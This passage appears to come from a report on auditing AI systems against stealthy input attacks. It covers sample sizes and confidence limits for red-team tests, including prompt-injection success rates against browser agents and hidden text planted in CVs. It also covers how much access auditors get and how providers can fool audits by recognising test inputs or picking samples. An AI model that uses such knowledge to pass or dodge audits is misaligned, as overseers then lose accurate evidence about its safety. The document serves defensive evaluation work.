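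Peer review may offer a better model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how a major AI conference, AAAI-26, used AI reviews alongside human ones and received 5,834 largely favourable survey responses. A survey can't show whether the reviews resist manipulation. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that any AI system used in peer review must first show that it does. It also describes an experiment at the NeurIPS 2026 conference that randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with unrestricted AI help or with structured AI help.

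An employer could use a similar design with invented applicants, so that no real applicant would lose an interview. Recruiters would work through a practice batch of CVs as they normally do, with hidden text in a random selection of them.

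## How many tests are enough, and what may an auditor conclude?

An employer who tests a hiring system with a practice batch of CVs has to decide how many to include and what a good result would prove. If the provider claims that hidden text never changes a ranking, one CV that moves up because of it disproves the claim, but a thousand that stay put don't prove it, because the next one might move. Most realistic claims allow a small failure rate, and how strongly the tests support such a claim depends on how many there were and how the tester chose them.

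### No successes in 100 attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds at a true rate p and a tester makes n independent attempts. The chance that none succeeds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds on 3% of attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 4.8%, so a result with no successes would be surprising if the true rate were 3% or more. The 95% upper limit is the success rate at which this chance is exactly 5%, which is 2.95% for 100 attempts. A tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

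For more than about 30 attempts, a shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication with a particular operation.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, but only for attacks of the kind tested. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.05% for an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) warns that somebody with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

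A tester who sees some failures needs more tests to support the same claim. The table shows how many it takes to bring the 95% upper limit on the failure rate down to 1%. The last column gives the chance that a fairly good system, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, would pass.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that the 0.5% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
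| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The smallest test takes little work but would reject this system nearly four times out of five. In the hospital example from the opening section, the system failed on three of 400 scans. The upper limit on its failure rate is 1.9%, so the auditor could support a claim of "below 2%" but not the provider's claim of "below 1%".

Detecting very rare failures takes far larger tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get through 520 test prompts without a failure 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and none of the eight public test sets she examined has that many. Kaur works for a security company, but the mathematics is standard.

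She also shows that a test result with one failure can support the lower of two possible failure rates. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 tests favours 0.5% by a factor of nearly seven, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five failures.

### When are attempts independent?

Suppose an attack always works on 3% of a hospital's scans and never works on the rest. A tester who attacks 100 different scans once each has a 4.8% chance of missing the problem. A tester who picks one scan at random and attacks it 100 times has a 97% chance of missing it, yet both testers could report "no successes in 100 attempts".

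Real systems usually fall between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that earlier Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. NIST's tests of hijacked agents showed the same pattern.

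Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 if repeated attempts on one object are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. For estimating an average success rate, n attempts on each object are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts per object. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the correction in the denominator, which survey researchers call the design effect. However large n becomes, the value never exceeds 1/ρ. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), researchers ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems. The median correlation was 0.74 with one style of prompt and 0.77 with another, so even endless repeats on a problem would have been worth only about 1.3 runs. Attacks on scans or faces may be less strongly correlated, so an auditor should estimate ρ from the test data. Repeats are still useful for finding out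 whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed against one particular object.

Similar objects cause a milder form of the same problem. If a tester writes 25 CVs from each template and ρ within a template is 0.1, Kaur's formula reduces 1,000 CVs to the equivalent of about 290 independent ones. She also describes a published safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts with harmful responses. The failure rate per prompt is 4/328, or 1.2%, but nobody can calculate the rate per response because the test counted prompts rather than individual harmful responses.

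Biometric laboratories face this problem whenever they reuse a mask. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login technology, sets certification rules in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). They require 15 fakes of each attack type, each copying a different person, and ten presentations of each fake, which makes 150 presentations per attack type. If ρ were 0.5, those 150 would give about as much information as 27 independent ones.

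### Choosing the next test after seeing the last

The calculations so far assume that the tester fixes the number of tests beforehand and picks the cases without looking at earlier results. Auditors hunting for weaknesses let earlier results guide them. If a blurred scan causes an error, they try more blurred scans, and they stop when they think they have seen enough.

Stopping early can create false alarms, because even a system that meets its target will have unlucky runs. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that someone who recalculates an ordinary significance test after every observation, and stops as soon as the result looks significant, is certain to reject a true claim eventually. Searching through groups of inputs also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs a separate test on each of ten groups,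 with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 40% risk of at least one.

An auditor who chooses difficult cases also cannot treat their failure rate as an average. If the auditor deliberately looks for hard scans and 12 of 40 fail, the hospital cannot conclude that 30% of all its scans would fail.

Kaur deals with this by counting the whole search as one trial. An expert who makes 100 attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, and a second trial requires a different person to start again without shared notes. The strength of a failed search as evidence depends on how well such searches separate weak systems from acceptable ones. In her invented example, a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure to break a system multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the team would break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure multiplies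 those odds by only 1.5. To estimate the 90% figure, the team has to try its methods on systems already known to be weak, which few laboratories report doing.

This approach is sound, but it needs several expensive campaigns to produce strong evidence. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues instead use the results of every test within a single search.

### Evidence as a running bet

Their method tests two hypotheses. The hypothesis about the model is that every sizeable group of inputs meets a target, such as 90% correct answers. A group is sizeable if it makes up at least a stated share of the system's inputs (5% in their experiments). The hypothesis about the auditor is that the auditor's search will find a group below the target.

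To test the hypothesis about the model, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each test, the auditor picks a group that looks weak, bets that it falls short, and randomly draws a case from it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes this kind of evidence as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

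In the simplest version, called a likelihood ratio, the auditor compares the target with a specific lower success rate. Suppose the target is 90% and the auditor bets on 80%. Each result multiplies the winnings by its probability under the 80% rate divided by its probability under the 90% rate:

- after a failure, 0.2 / 0.1 = 2
- after a correct answer, 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.889

If the group really achieves 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the group does better than 90%, the auditor loses on average. This is true whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever they stop, as long as both decisions use only past results.

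The auditor starts with one unit and rejects the hypothesis that the system meets its target when the winnings reach 1 divided by the permitted error rate, which is 20 units for a 5% error rate. If the system does meet its target, at most one auditor in 20 can reach 20 units, because otherwise the average winnings would exceed one unit, which is impossible in a fair game.

Seven failures in 20 tests bring the auditor's winnings to 2⁷ × 0.889¹³, or about 27.7, which is enough to reject the claim. Six failures bring them to about 12.3, which is not enough, but the auditor may keep testing. A failure on the next test would double the winnings to 24.6, and the auditor could then reject the claim.

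The betting method lets the auditor change groups and stop at any time, but it needs seven failures in 20 tests to reject the claim. An auditor who had fixed both the group and the number of tests in advance could have rejected it after five.

The number of tests also depends heavily on how bad the weak group is. These are approximate averages for an auditor who bets on the right group from the start:

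| True failure rate in the group | Tests needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 15 |
| 30% | 24 |
| 20% | 67 |
| 15% | 780 |
| 12% | The winnings tend to shrink |

A group with a 12% failure rate misses the 90% target, but this bet usually won't show it. An auditor who cares about small shortfalls should bet on a failure rate closer to 10%, although large shortfalls will then take more tests to prove.

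A slow start also reduces the winnings. If the system answers correctly twenty times while the auditor is still searching, they fall to about 0.09, and reaching 20 then takes eight failures in a row instead of five. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed versions that estimate the failure rate from earlier results, or divide the stake among the moments when the search might begin to succeed.

The betting method still requires independent cases. If an auditor attacked one scan ten times and counted ten separate bets, a single weakness could multiply the winnings by about a thousand. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which concerns AI models that read stock charts, recommends placing one bet on each independent block of results. For a hospital, that could mean one bet per scan.

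### What counts as a pass?

Low winnings do not show that the system is robust, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. The auditor therefore also tests whether the search was going to succeed. The hypothesis is that, from some point within a fixed number of tests, which Zhou and colleagues call the budget, every group the search picks will be below the target. They prove that no valid method can usefully reject this hypothesis before the budget runs out.

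From then on, the auditor bets that the chosen groups meet the target. With a target of 90% and a bet on 95%, each correct answer multiplies these winnings by 1.056 and each failure halves them. The winnings reach 20 after 56 correct answers in a row, and one failure cancels the gain from about 13 correct answers. With a budget of 40, an audit cannot pass before the 95th test. It can also end without rejecting either hypothesis.

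A pass means that this search did not settle on a weak group. It supports a claim that the whole system is robust only if the search would eventually have settled on a failing group if one existed. Even then, the mathematical result holds only as the budget grows without limit. A weak auditor can pass a bad system without making a statistical mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest combining expert knowledge, which helps when there is little data, with automated searches that keep exploring unfamiliar inputs.

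### How well did the method work?

Zhou and colleagues first simulated a model answering 448 difficult science questions, with a target accuracy of 85%. The worst version answered 25–40% of chemistry questions correctly, and the mildest flawed version answered 60–77% correctly. The model met the target in biology and physics. They ran 100 simulated audits for each condition, with at most 250 tests per audit.

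An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it in 15–25 tests. Among auditors who had to search, those who learned from earlier results did substantially better than those who followed a fixed plan, who often passed a flawed model. When the model had no weak group, auditors usually passed it whichever method they used, but the better searches needed more tests because they kept finding the cases where the model was weakest.

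The second experiment used real output from a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People checked 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories, and 11 categories fell below the target of 83%. In 40 repeated audits of up to 400 tests, the automated search learned to concentrate on the weak categories, although it was not given the category of each case. How often it sampled a category had a correlation of −0.84 with the system's accuracy in that category.

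These are good results for finding hidden weak spots with few tests. But none of the experiments involved an attacker, and the simulations used invented accuracy figures. The auditors were programs, so the experiments don't show how well human experts would search.

### Attacks that are too rare to count

The minimum share matters for security because manipulated inputs can be too rare to reach it. In the earlier detector example, ten inputs in a million, or 0.001%, were manipulated. With a minimum share of 5%, a system could fail on every one of them and still satisfy the model's hypothesis. In the clinical experiment, each category made up 3.6% of the comparisons, so one failing category would have been too small to count by itself. Lowering the minimum would extend the claim to rarer groups, but the auditor would need longer to find them.

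An auditor can also generate the test inputs, for example by applying a stated attack to genuine scans. Zhou and colleagues recommend describing the result in terms of how the auditor generated the inputs. With generated inputs, a failing group may be much rarer in real use than the minimum share. A pass covers only inputs that the generator tends to produce, so it does not cover an attacker who uses a different method. A certificate, by contrast, covers every change within its stated range, however rare, but only for the inputs certified.

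### Who decides what is good enough?

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticise the draft AI Act for requiring extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They argue that a pass mark should come from a risk analysis of the particular use, and that testers should check it on fresh random samples from a precisely defined area of application. They reject fixed certification datasets because information about them would leak into training.

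For attacks, the calculation might begin with the losses an organisation can bear. Suppose a bank expects 2,000 attempts a year with fake faces and can tolerate 20 successes. It needs an attack success rate of no more than 1%, and supporting that claim takes at least 299 independent tests in which no attack succeeds. The bank should set this limit separately for each attack type, as biometric standards do. Random sampling from ordinary use suits Nessler and colleagues' main concern, everyday reliability, but the bank would learn very little about fake faces from it.

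To pass the FIDO Alliance's test for remote face checks, a system must accept no more than 10 of the 150 presentations of each attack type (7%) and fewer than 4% of presentations across all 14 types. The rules set no confidence limit for these counts. Even if all 150 presentations were independent, ten acceptances would be compatible with a true rate of about 11%. The rules also let a user try up to five times. At a true rate of 7%, five independent tries would give an attacker a 30% chance of success.

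The confidence level is a choice as well. For mistaken matches between different people, FIDO sets the upper limit on the error rate at 80% confidence instead of the usual 95%. With no errors in 300 comparisons, that limit is 0.54% instead of 1%. FIDO has also changed the share of fakes a system may accept. A 2018 draft allowed up to 20% for most attack types and 50% for the rest, a 2020 version allowed 7%, and since 2021 the rules for biometric logins have had separate levels at 15% and 7%. The editors of those rules come from a university, FIDO, Amazon and iProov, which sells face checks.

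Kaur derives the amount of evidence required from how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, the tests have to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. It then takes 915 tests without a failure to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. A provider losing sales during a delay would probably weigh the two errors very differently from a patient whose urgent scan goes to the back of the queue.

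Under the AI Act, the provider makes this choice, but if it is too lenient, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Zhou and colleagues advise choosing the target, minimum share and budget with experts in the field, and checking whether other reasonable values would change the verdict. They suggest that the budget could reflect how many cases a typical user would try, but an audit for attacks should assume someone more persistent.

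An auditor who thinks the provider's pass mark is too lenient should say so before testing starts, because a mark chosen after the results are known can make almost any system pass or fail. The audit report should give the counts and the upper limit on the true success rate alongside the verdict, so that a hospital can apply a stricter standard of its own. For example, if three of 400 attacks succeeded and the true rate could be as high as 1.9%, the hospital can decide whether that is acceptable for its patients.

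## What must the auditor be able to see, and can a provider mislead the audit?

The figures in an audit report depend partly on what the provider let the auditor see. A result of three failures in 400 attacks means little if the auditor had to guess which attacks to try, and even less if the provider supplied a different version of the system from the one the hospital uses.

### What each level of access can establish

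Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows. One level is grey-box access, where the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. The table applies their list to input attacks.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send altered inputs, search by trial and error, try attacks designed on another model | Whether the attacks tried work on the system supplied |
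| Grey-box | Use the probabilities to guide the search | The same with fewer queries, and how close a failed attack came |
| White-box | Calculate gradients, alter the model's intermediate calculations, train it further | How the model holds up against much stronger attacks |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, data, deployment records and earlier test results | Which version is in use, what surrounds the model, and which weaknesses the provider already knows about |

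White-box access and documents answer different questions, so many audits will need both.

### Is it enough to query the system?

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor needs to do more than send queries to the system. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble, and such guesses are unreliable for finding adversarial examples and backdoors. The auditor also can't test the parts of the system separately. If a filter blocks an altered image before it reaches the model, the auditor doesn't learn whether the model itself would have withstood the attack.

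Many black-box attacks are also indirect versions of white-box ones. Some use a large number of queries to estimate the gradient, which an auditor with white-box access could calculate directly. Others are designed on a public model in the hope that they also work on the target. White-box access saves the auditor time, which matters because an audit may last only a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is in use.

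The argument is weaker for language models. Gradients are harder to use on text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on these models involve people writing the text. For auditing a CV-screening product, knowing how the software extracts text from a file may be more useful than having the model's parameters.

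*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box access suits any kind of model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and guarantees results that match how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the auditor's queries go to the same system as everyone else's and get the same treatment.

Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it can create undeserved trust in the system. They want auditors to disclose what access they had, a modest request that would help a hospital compare two reports.

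### Providers' concerns and possible compromises

Providers have reasons to limit access. A leak could reveal trade secrets and let attackers use white-box methods themselves. An audit may also expose weaknesses that harm the provider's reputation or lead to legal claims.

Cost is another concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that its lowest level of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. These figures are for audits of companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, so an audit of one hiring product should cost much less.

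An auditor can have deep access without receiving a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the model stays on the provider's servers and the auditor runs white-box tests remotely. The auditor could also develop the tests on a mock version of the model and have them run on the real one. These arrangements are hard to secure because some intermediate results could let the auditor reconstruct the model.

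Alternatively, the auditor can work in a secure room on the provider's premises. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already visit nuclear sites, which are at least as sensitive. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties could reduce the risk further. Casper and colleagues suggest that a provider's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

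If the auditor works on the provider's premises, the provider may watch the tests and prepare for the next ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* says the test environment should prevent the provider from observing or influencing the tests. It describes a trial of protected hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but the trial covered only small systems that were not in production. If a provider refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

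### What can an assessor obtain under the AI Act?

When the Act requires a notified body to assess a system, Annex VII sets out what that body may see. It gives other outsiders no rights. According to the text in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the technical documentation and has further powers over four things:

- **Data.** It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, but only as far as its task requires. The provider can give this access remotely.
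- **Tests.** It can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- **The trained model.** It can get access to the model and its parameters if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons, and laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.
- **Premises.** It can visit the places where the provider designs, develops and tests the system. It must also carry out periodic audits, which may include new tests.

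The condition on access to the model could make attack testing harder. A defence that only obstructs the attacker's search can look sound in black-box tests, so the assessor may have no suspicious result to justify requesting access. The assessor could still argue that black-box tests cannot establish whether the system resists attackers who know the model.

When the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, they left the wording of Annex VII unchanged but rewrote the rule on which parts of it apply to medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. The powers over data, tests, the model and premises all apply to those products. The rule does not list the point on later changes, so the products' own laws presumably govern such changes.

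The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office powers over certain systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the office supervises a company's hiring software if it is based on the company's own language model, but national authorities normally remain responsible if it uses another company's model. The office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and appoint independent auditors. Companies that supply misleading information face fines.

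A provider that rents a model from another company may not have the model's parameters to show an assessor. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs in order to comply. It is less clear whether an assessor could use that agreement to inspect the supplier's model.

### When the tested system is not the real one

An audit can accurately describe the system tested and still be wrong about the one people use. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of Volkswagen, which designed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them.

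*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Meta monitored the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found, so the platform looked cleaner to the regulators than it was. A mismatch can also arise without any attempt to deceive. The paper mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice.

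In the hospital example, suppose that 12 of the 400 attacks really succeed and the acceptance criterion allows three. A provider that recognised the test scans would have to falsify only nine answers to pass. The auditor can guard against this by secretly sending some of the same scans to the copy installed at the hospital and comparing the answers. Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of catching at least one falsified answer:

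1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m is the number of falsified answers, n the total number of answers, k the number of answers the auditor can check, and q the chance that the provider doesn't recognise a given check. If the provider recognises none of the checks, the auditor has a 37% chance of catching the provider with 20 checks and a 90% chance with 100. This assumes that an honest system always gives the same answer to the same scan. The comparison could also show that the provider accidentally supplied the wrong version.

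### Hiding the auditor's questions

Godinot and colleagues developed a method for fairness audits that makes falsification harder. These audits compare how often two groups get a favourable decision. In an ordinary audit with 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider can hide a disparity of one percentage point with only two false answers.

Under their protocol, the provider and auditor first agree on a large set of inputs. The provider answers all of them and locks in the answers cryptographically. The auditor then reads a random selection using private information retrieval, which prevents the provider from learning which answers were read. The provider therefore has to falsify more answers to be fairly sure of passing.

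The researchers simulated a provider that wanted to hide half of its disparity. In a test comparing racial groups in criminal-justice data, the number of false answers rose from 39 to 156, and the chance of detection with 50 checks rose from 68% to 90%. In a test on hate-speech data, where one group was small and the disparity slight, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

These gains depend on how cautious the provider is. In the simulations, the provider removed the whole disparity because it wanted a high chance of passing. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could falsify about half as many answers, and the protocol would then hardly improve the chance of catching it.

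The protocol also assumes that the regulator can impose it, that the agreed inputs represent real use, and that the auditor already knows some of the true answers. Godinot and colleagues say it can be adapted to other measures, but they tested it only on fairness. It would be difficult to use with adaptive attacks, in which the tester chooses each new input after seeing earlier answers, because the protocol fixes all the inputs beforehand and shows them to the provider.

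### Unrepresentative samples and later changes

A provider can also mislead an auditor with genuine answers by choosing which cases the auditor sees. Lafargue and colleagues studied this, again only for fairness audits. In their simulations, a company gives the auditor a sample of its data, and a supervisory authority can compare the sample with the full dataset. The company is dishonest and tries to make the sample look both fair and representative.

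The test required the less favoured group to get favourable decisions at least 80% as often as the other group. All seven full datasets failed. With samples a tenth the size of the full data, the simulated company could pass on three of the seven without any of seven statistical checks detecting the manipulation. In data on bank-account fraud, the true ratio was 35%, but an undetected sample had a ratio of 100%. When the sample was twice as large, the highest undetected ratio was 80%.

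These results assume that the company knows which checks the authority will use. An authority without the full dataset could not make the comparison. Lafargue and colleagues recommend using large samples, combining checks, and not letting the company choose the sample freely.

The advice also applies to attack tests, although the study did not cover them. A provider that picked the 400 scans could favour clear-cut cases, which are probably harder to attack, and still match the hospital's mix of ages and scanners. The auditor should therefore draw the scans at random from the hospital's own records.

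Even if the provider is honest, an audit goes out of date when the system changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each conclusion should state the version and settings it covers and lapse when something important changes, but acknowledges there is no agreement yet on what counts as important. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they need a new assessment. This relies on the provider to recognise which changes matter, and a small change to the resizing software may not look like a security issue.

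### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor who hopes for more work from a provider has a reason to go easy on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough because the auditor could still lose the next contract over a critical report. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that audit firms keep consulting separate, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Few companies build the most advanced models, so their auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit, while auditors of hiring or medical products have many more potential clients.

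The AI Act lets the provider choose its notified body, but the provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another one, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. For systems under the AI Office that need outside assessment, the Commission, rather than the provider, chooses the notified body, but the provider still pays it directly.

An independent auditor can still consider the provider's input. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and that their objections should be on record. Readers can then see what the company disputed and how the auditor responded.

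### Testers without a contract

Independent researchers have found many of the weaknesses described in earlier sections without being hired to look for them. They may face legal trouble because attacking a live service can break its terms of use and, in some countries, possibly computer-crime laws. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that providers of general-purpose AI promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow set rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for governments to provide such protection too, but only for testers who act in good faith and follow established practice, so that it doesn't excuse careless harm. Providers of face checks or hiring software could make the same promise.

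Software security has an established practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the company gets time to fix it, and the details then become public. Longpre says in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that AI companies are far behind other fields in their infrastructure for finding and fixing flaws.

The process is harder for AI because the same attack may work on several companies' products. *Position* therefore calls for a shared system that passes reports to everyone who may be affected. For a scan-sorting product, that should include the hospitals that use it as well as the provider. Retraining and retesting a model may take months, but a hospital that knows about the flaw can meanwhile have staff check more scans by hand. If the provider does nothing, the tester must decide whether to publish anyway. The tester could publish the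 success rate and test conditions but withhold the altered inputs, which would warn users without giving attackers working examples.

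## What would a full audit contain from start to finish?

Besides attack tests, sample sizes and access, a full audit requires someone to decide what the system should withstand, check the data, find out what staff do with a suspicious result, and notice when a later change makes the conclusion out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues list 44 requirements for a robustness audit, to their knowledge the first such list. The requirements specify what an audit should cover, and the auditor chooses the method.

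### Where do the 44 requirements come from?

The researchers searched three academic databases and Google Scholar, screened 2,890 records and kept 74 studies. They derived 43 requirements from these studies under 16 headings, such as data, evaluation and monitoring. In July and August 2026, they invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They received 128 usable responses.

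Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% were 4 or 5. At least 75% of respondents agreed with 41 of the requirements, which the researchers counted as strong support. The other two fell short of that threshold: deciding whom to involve according to the risk they face (71.88%) and training the model to be more robust (73.44%). The training requirement may have fallen short because training is the provider's job. One respondent complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and the final version only requires the auditor to assess whether such training works.

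Most other objections concerned how strictly to apply the requirements. Several respondents wanted common metrics but not a fixed set of tools. The requirement to use standard metrics drew the most disagreement (10.94%), although 82.81% agreed with it. One respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and others thought an audit could be valid without dashboards or automated tests in the provider's release process. The researchers clarified the wording but kept every requirement. They also added a 44th, on components from other companies, after two respondents pointed out that it was missing. Nobody has rated this requirement because it was added after the responses came in.

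These ratings are weak evidence that the list is right. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience assessing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. It is also hard to disagree with a requirement such as checking the quality of the data. The consulting firm Deloitte helped fund the study, but the researchers say it had no role in the design or analysis.

The literature search probably missed many technical papers on attacks because it required words for practitioners, such as "developer", and for methods, such as "interview" or "survey". The list covers robustness in general, including noise, poor lighting and changes in the data. It mentions adversarial examples as one kind of test, but none of the 44 requirements calls for an adaptive attack or for measuring whether people notice an altered input. An auditor concerned with stealthy attacks would have to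 add both tests.

The biggest limitation is that the researchers have not tried the list in a real audit, so they don't know whether it improves audits or whether two auditors using it would reach the same conclusion.

### The audit in twelve steps

The list does not give an order of work, so the steps below cover the requirements most relevant to stealthy input attacks in the order an auditor would need them, with a separate step for the threat model.

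| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and claim | The provider's description of the system and its intended use | A claim precise enough to test, and a list of what it leaves out | The auditor picks a convenient test and words the claim to fit it |
| 2. Threat model | The claim, past incidents and the ways outsiders can reach the input | The goal, knowledge, access and means of each attacker | The attacker in the test is unlike any the operator faces |
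| 3. Access | The claim and the threat model | A written agreement on what the auditor may inspect, and for how long | The auditor accepts limits on access but does not narrow the conclusion |
| 4. Data | The operator's own records | A documented sample with checked labels | The sample lacks rare but important cases |
| 5. Tests | The sample, the threat model and the installed version | Counts of failures for the model and for the whole system | The model passes and nobody tests the parts around it |
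| 6. Human oversight | The operator's working procedures | How often staff notice an altered input, and what they can do about it | Staff approve results as a formality |
| 7. Outside components | A list of everything that other companies supply | The effect each component could have, and what the auditor could not examine | A supplier changes a component without telling anyone |
| 8. Judgement | The evidence and the acceptance criterion | A finding that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient | Someone sets the criterion after seeing the results |
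| 9. Report | The results of the first eight steps | Findings, limits and unresolved problems, in terms the operator understands | The summary claims more than the tests covered |
| 10. Fixes | The list of problems | A changed system with new test results | The provider treats the fix itself as proof that it works |
| 11. Monitoring | The threat model and the remaining weaknesses | Logs, alerts and people responsible for them | The logs omit what the model received |
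| 12. Reassessment | News of changes, incidents and new attacks | A conclusion that the auditor confirms, narrows or withdraws | Nobody tells the auditor about a change |

Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to start with the claim and then choose tests to match it. Many published attacks come as ready-made software, which can tempt auditors to choose the tests first. People who know the work should also join the planning before the auditor settles the tests and the acceptance criterion. A radiologist, for example, can say which altered scans would look odd to a colleague.

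The auditor checks the data for wrong labels, duplicates and images that the provider also used for training. The auditor should then compare results across groups, such as scans from an old scanner and a new one, since an average can hide poor results in one group.

When a test reveals a failure, the auditor must find which part of the system caused it. If the resizing software caused a wrong answer, retraining the model may not help. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing the failure and checking whether the evidence supports the suspected cause. Tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model can suggest a cause, but their explanations can be unstable, and the researchers advise against treating them as proof.

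Some human reviewers can only look at the system's results, while others can correct them or stop the system. One survey respondent warned of "rubber-stamping", in which a reviewer approves whatever the system proposes. The auditor therefore has to find out what reviewers do in practice as well as what the procedures allow.

The provider may fix a problem by cleaning the training data, changing how the system is trained, or adding a check on the outputs, such as sending uncertain cases to a person. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to track each problem until someone resolves it or formally accepts it, and to compare the system before and after the fix. That comparison should include accuracy on ordinary inputs.

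Few audits will have enough time and money for every test. The researchers say auditors who can't run them all should limit their conclusion to what the tests they ran covered.

### Components from other companies

A scan-sorting product may contain a published image model, a software library that resizes pictures and a cloud service that runs both, each from a different organisation. A change to any of them could affect how well the product withstands attacks. Under the 44th requirement, auditors must identify such components, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion.

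Owotogbe and colleagues suggest two kinds of record for this. A software bill of materials lists a product's software components and what they depend on. An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets, settings and their origins. An auditor who knows which published model a product uses can test it with attacks designed for that model. Attackers could use the same information, so a provider may prefer to show the record to the auditor in confidence.

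These records don't show how the components behave, and they can go out of date. Outdated records are a particular problem if the provider rents a model over the internet, because the supplier can change the model while the product's version number stays the same. If the supplier doesn't announce changes, the auditor can vouch for the product only as it was on the dates of the tests. The amended AI Act requires a written agreement between the two companies, which could oblige the supplier to give notice of changes.

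### One scan-sorting system from start to finish

The hospital and all the numbers in this example are invented. The acceptance criterion allows three successful attacks out of 773, which is the most that would support a claim of "below 1%" with 95% confidence.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope and claim | The provider claims that fewer than 1% of attacks on urgent chest X-rays succeed against version 3.1. An attack succeeds if the scan loses its urgent mark and the radiographer does not report it as suspect. The claim leaves out CT scans. |
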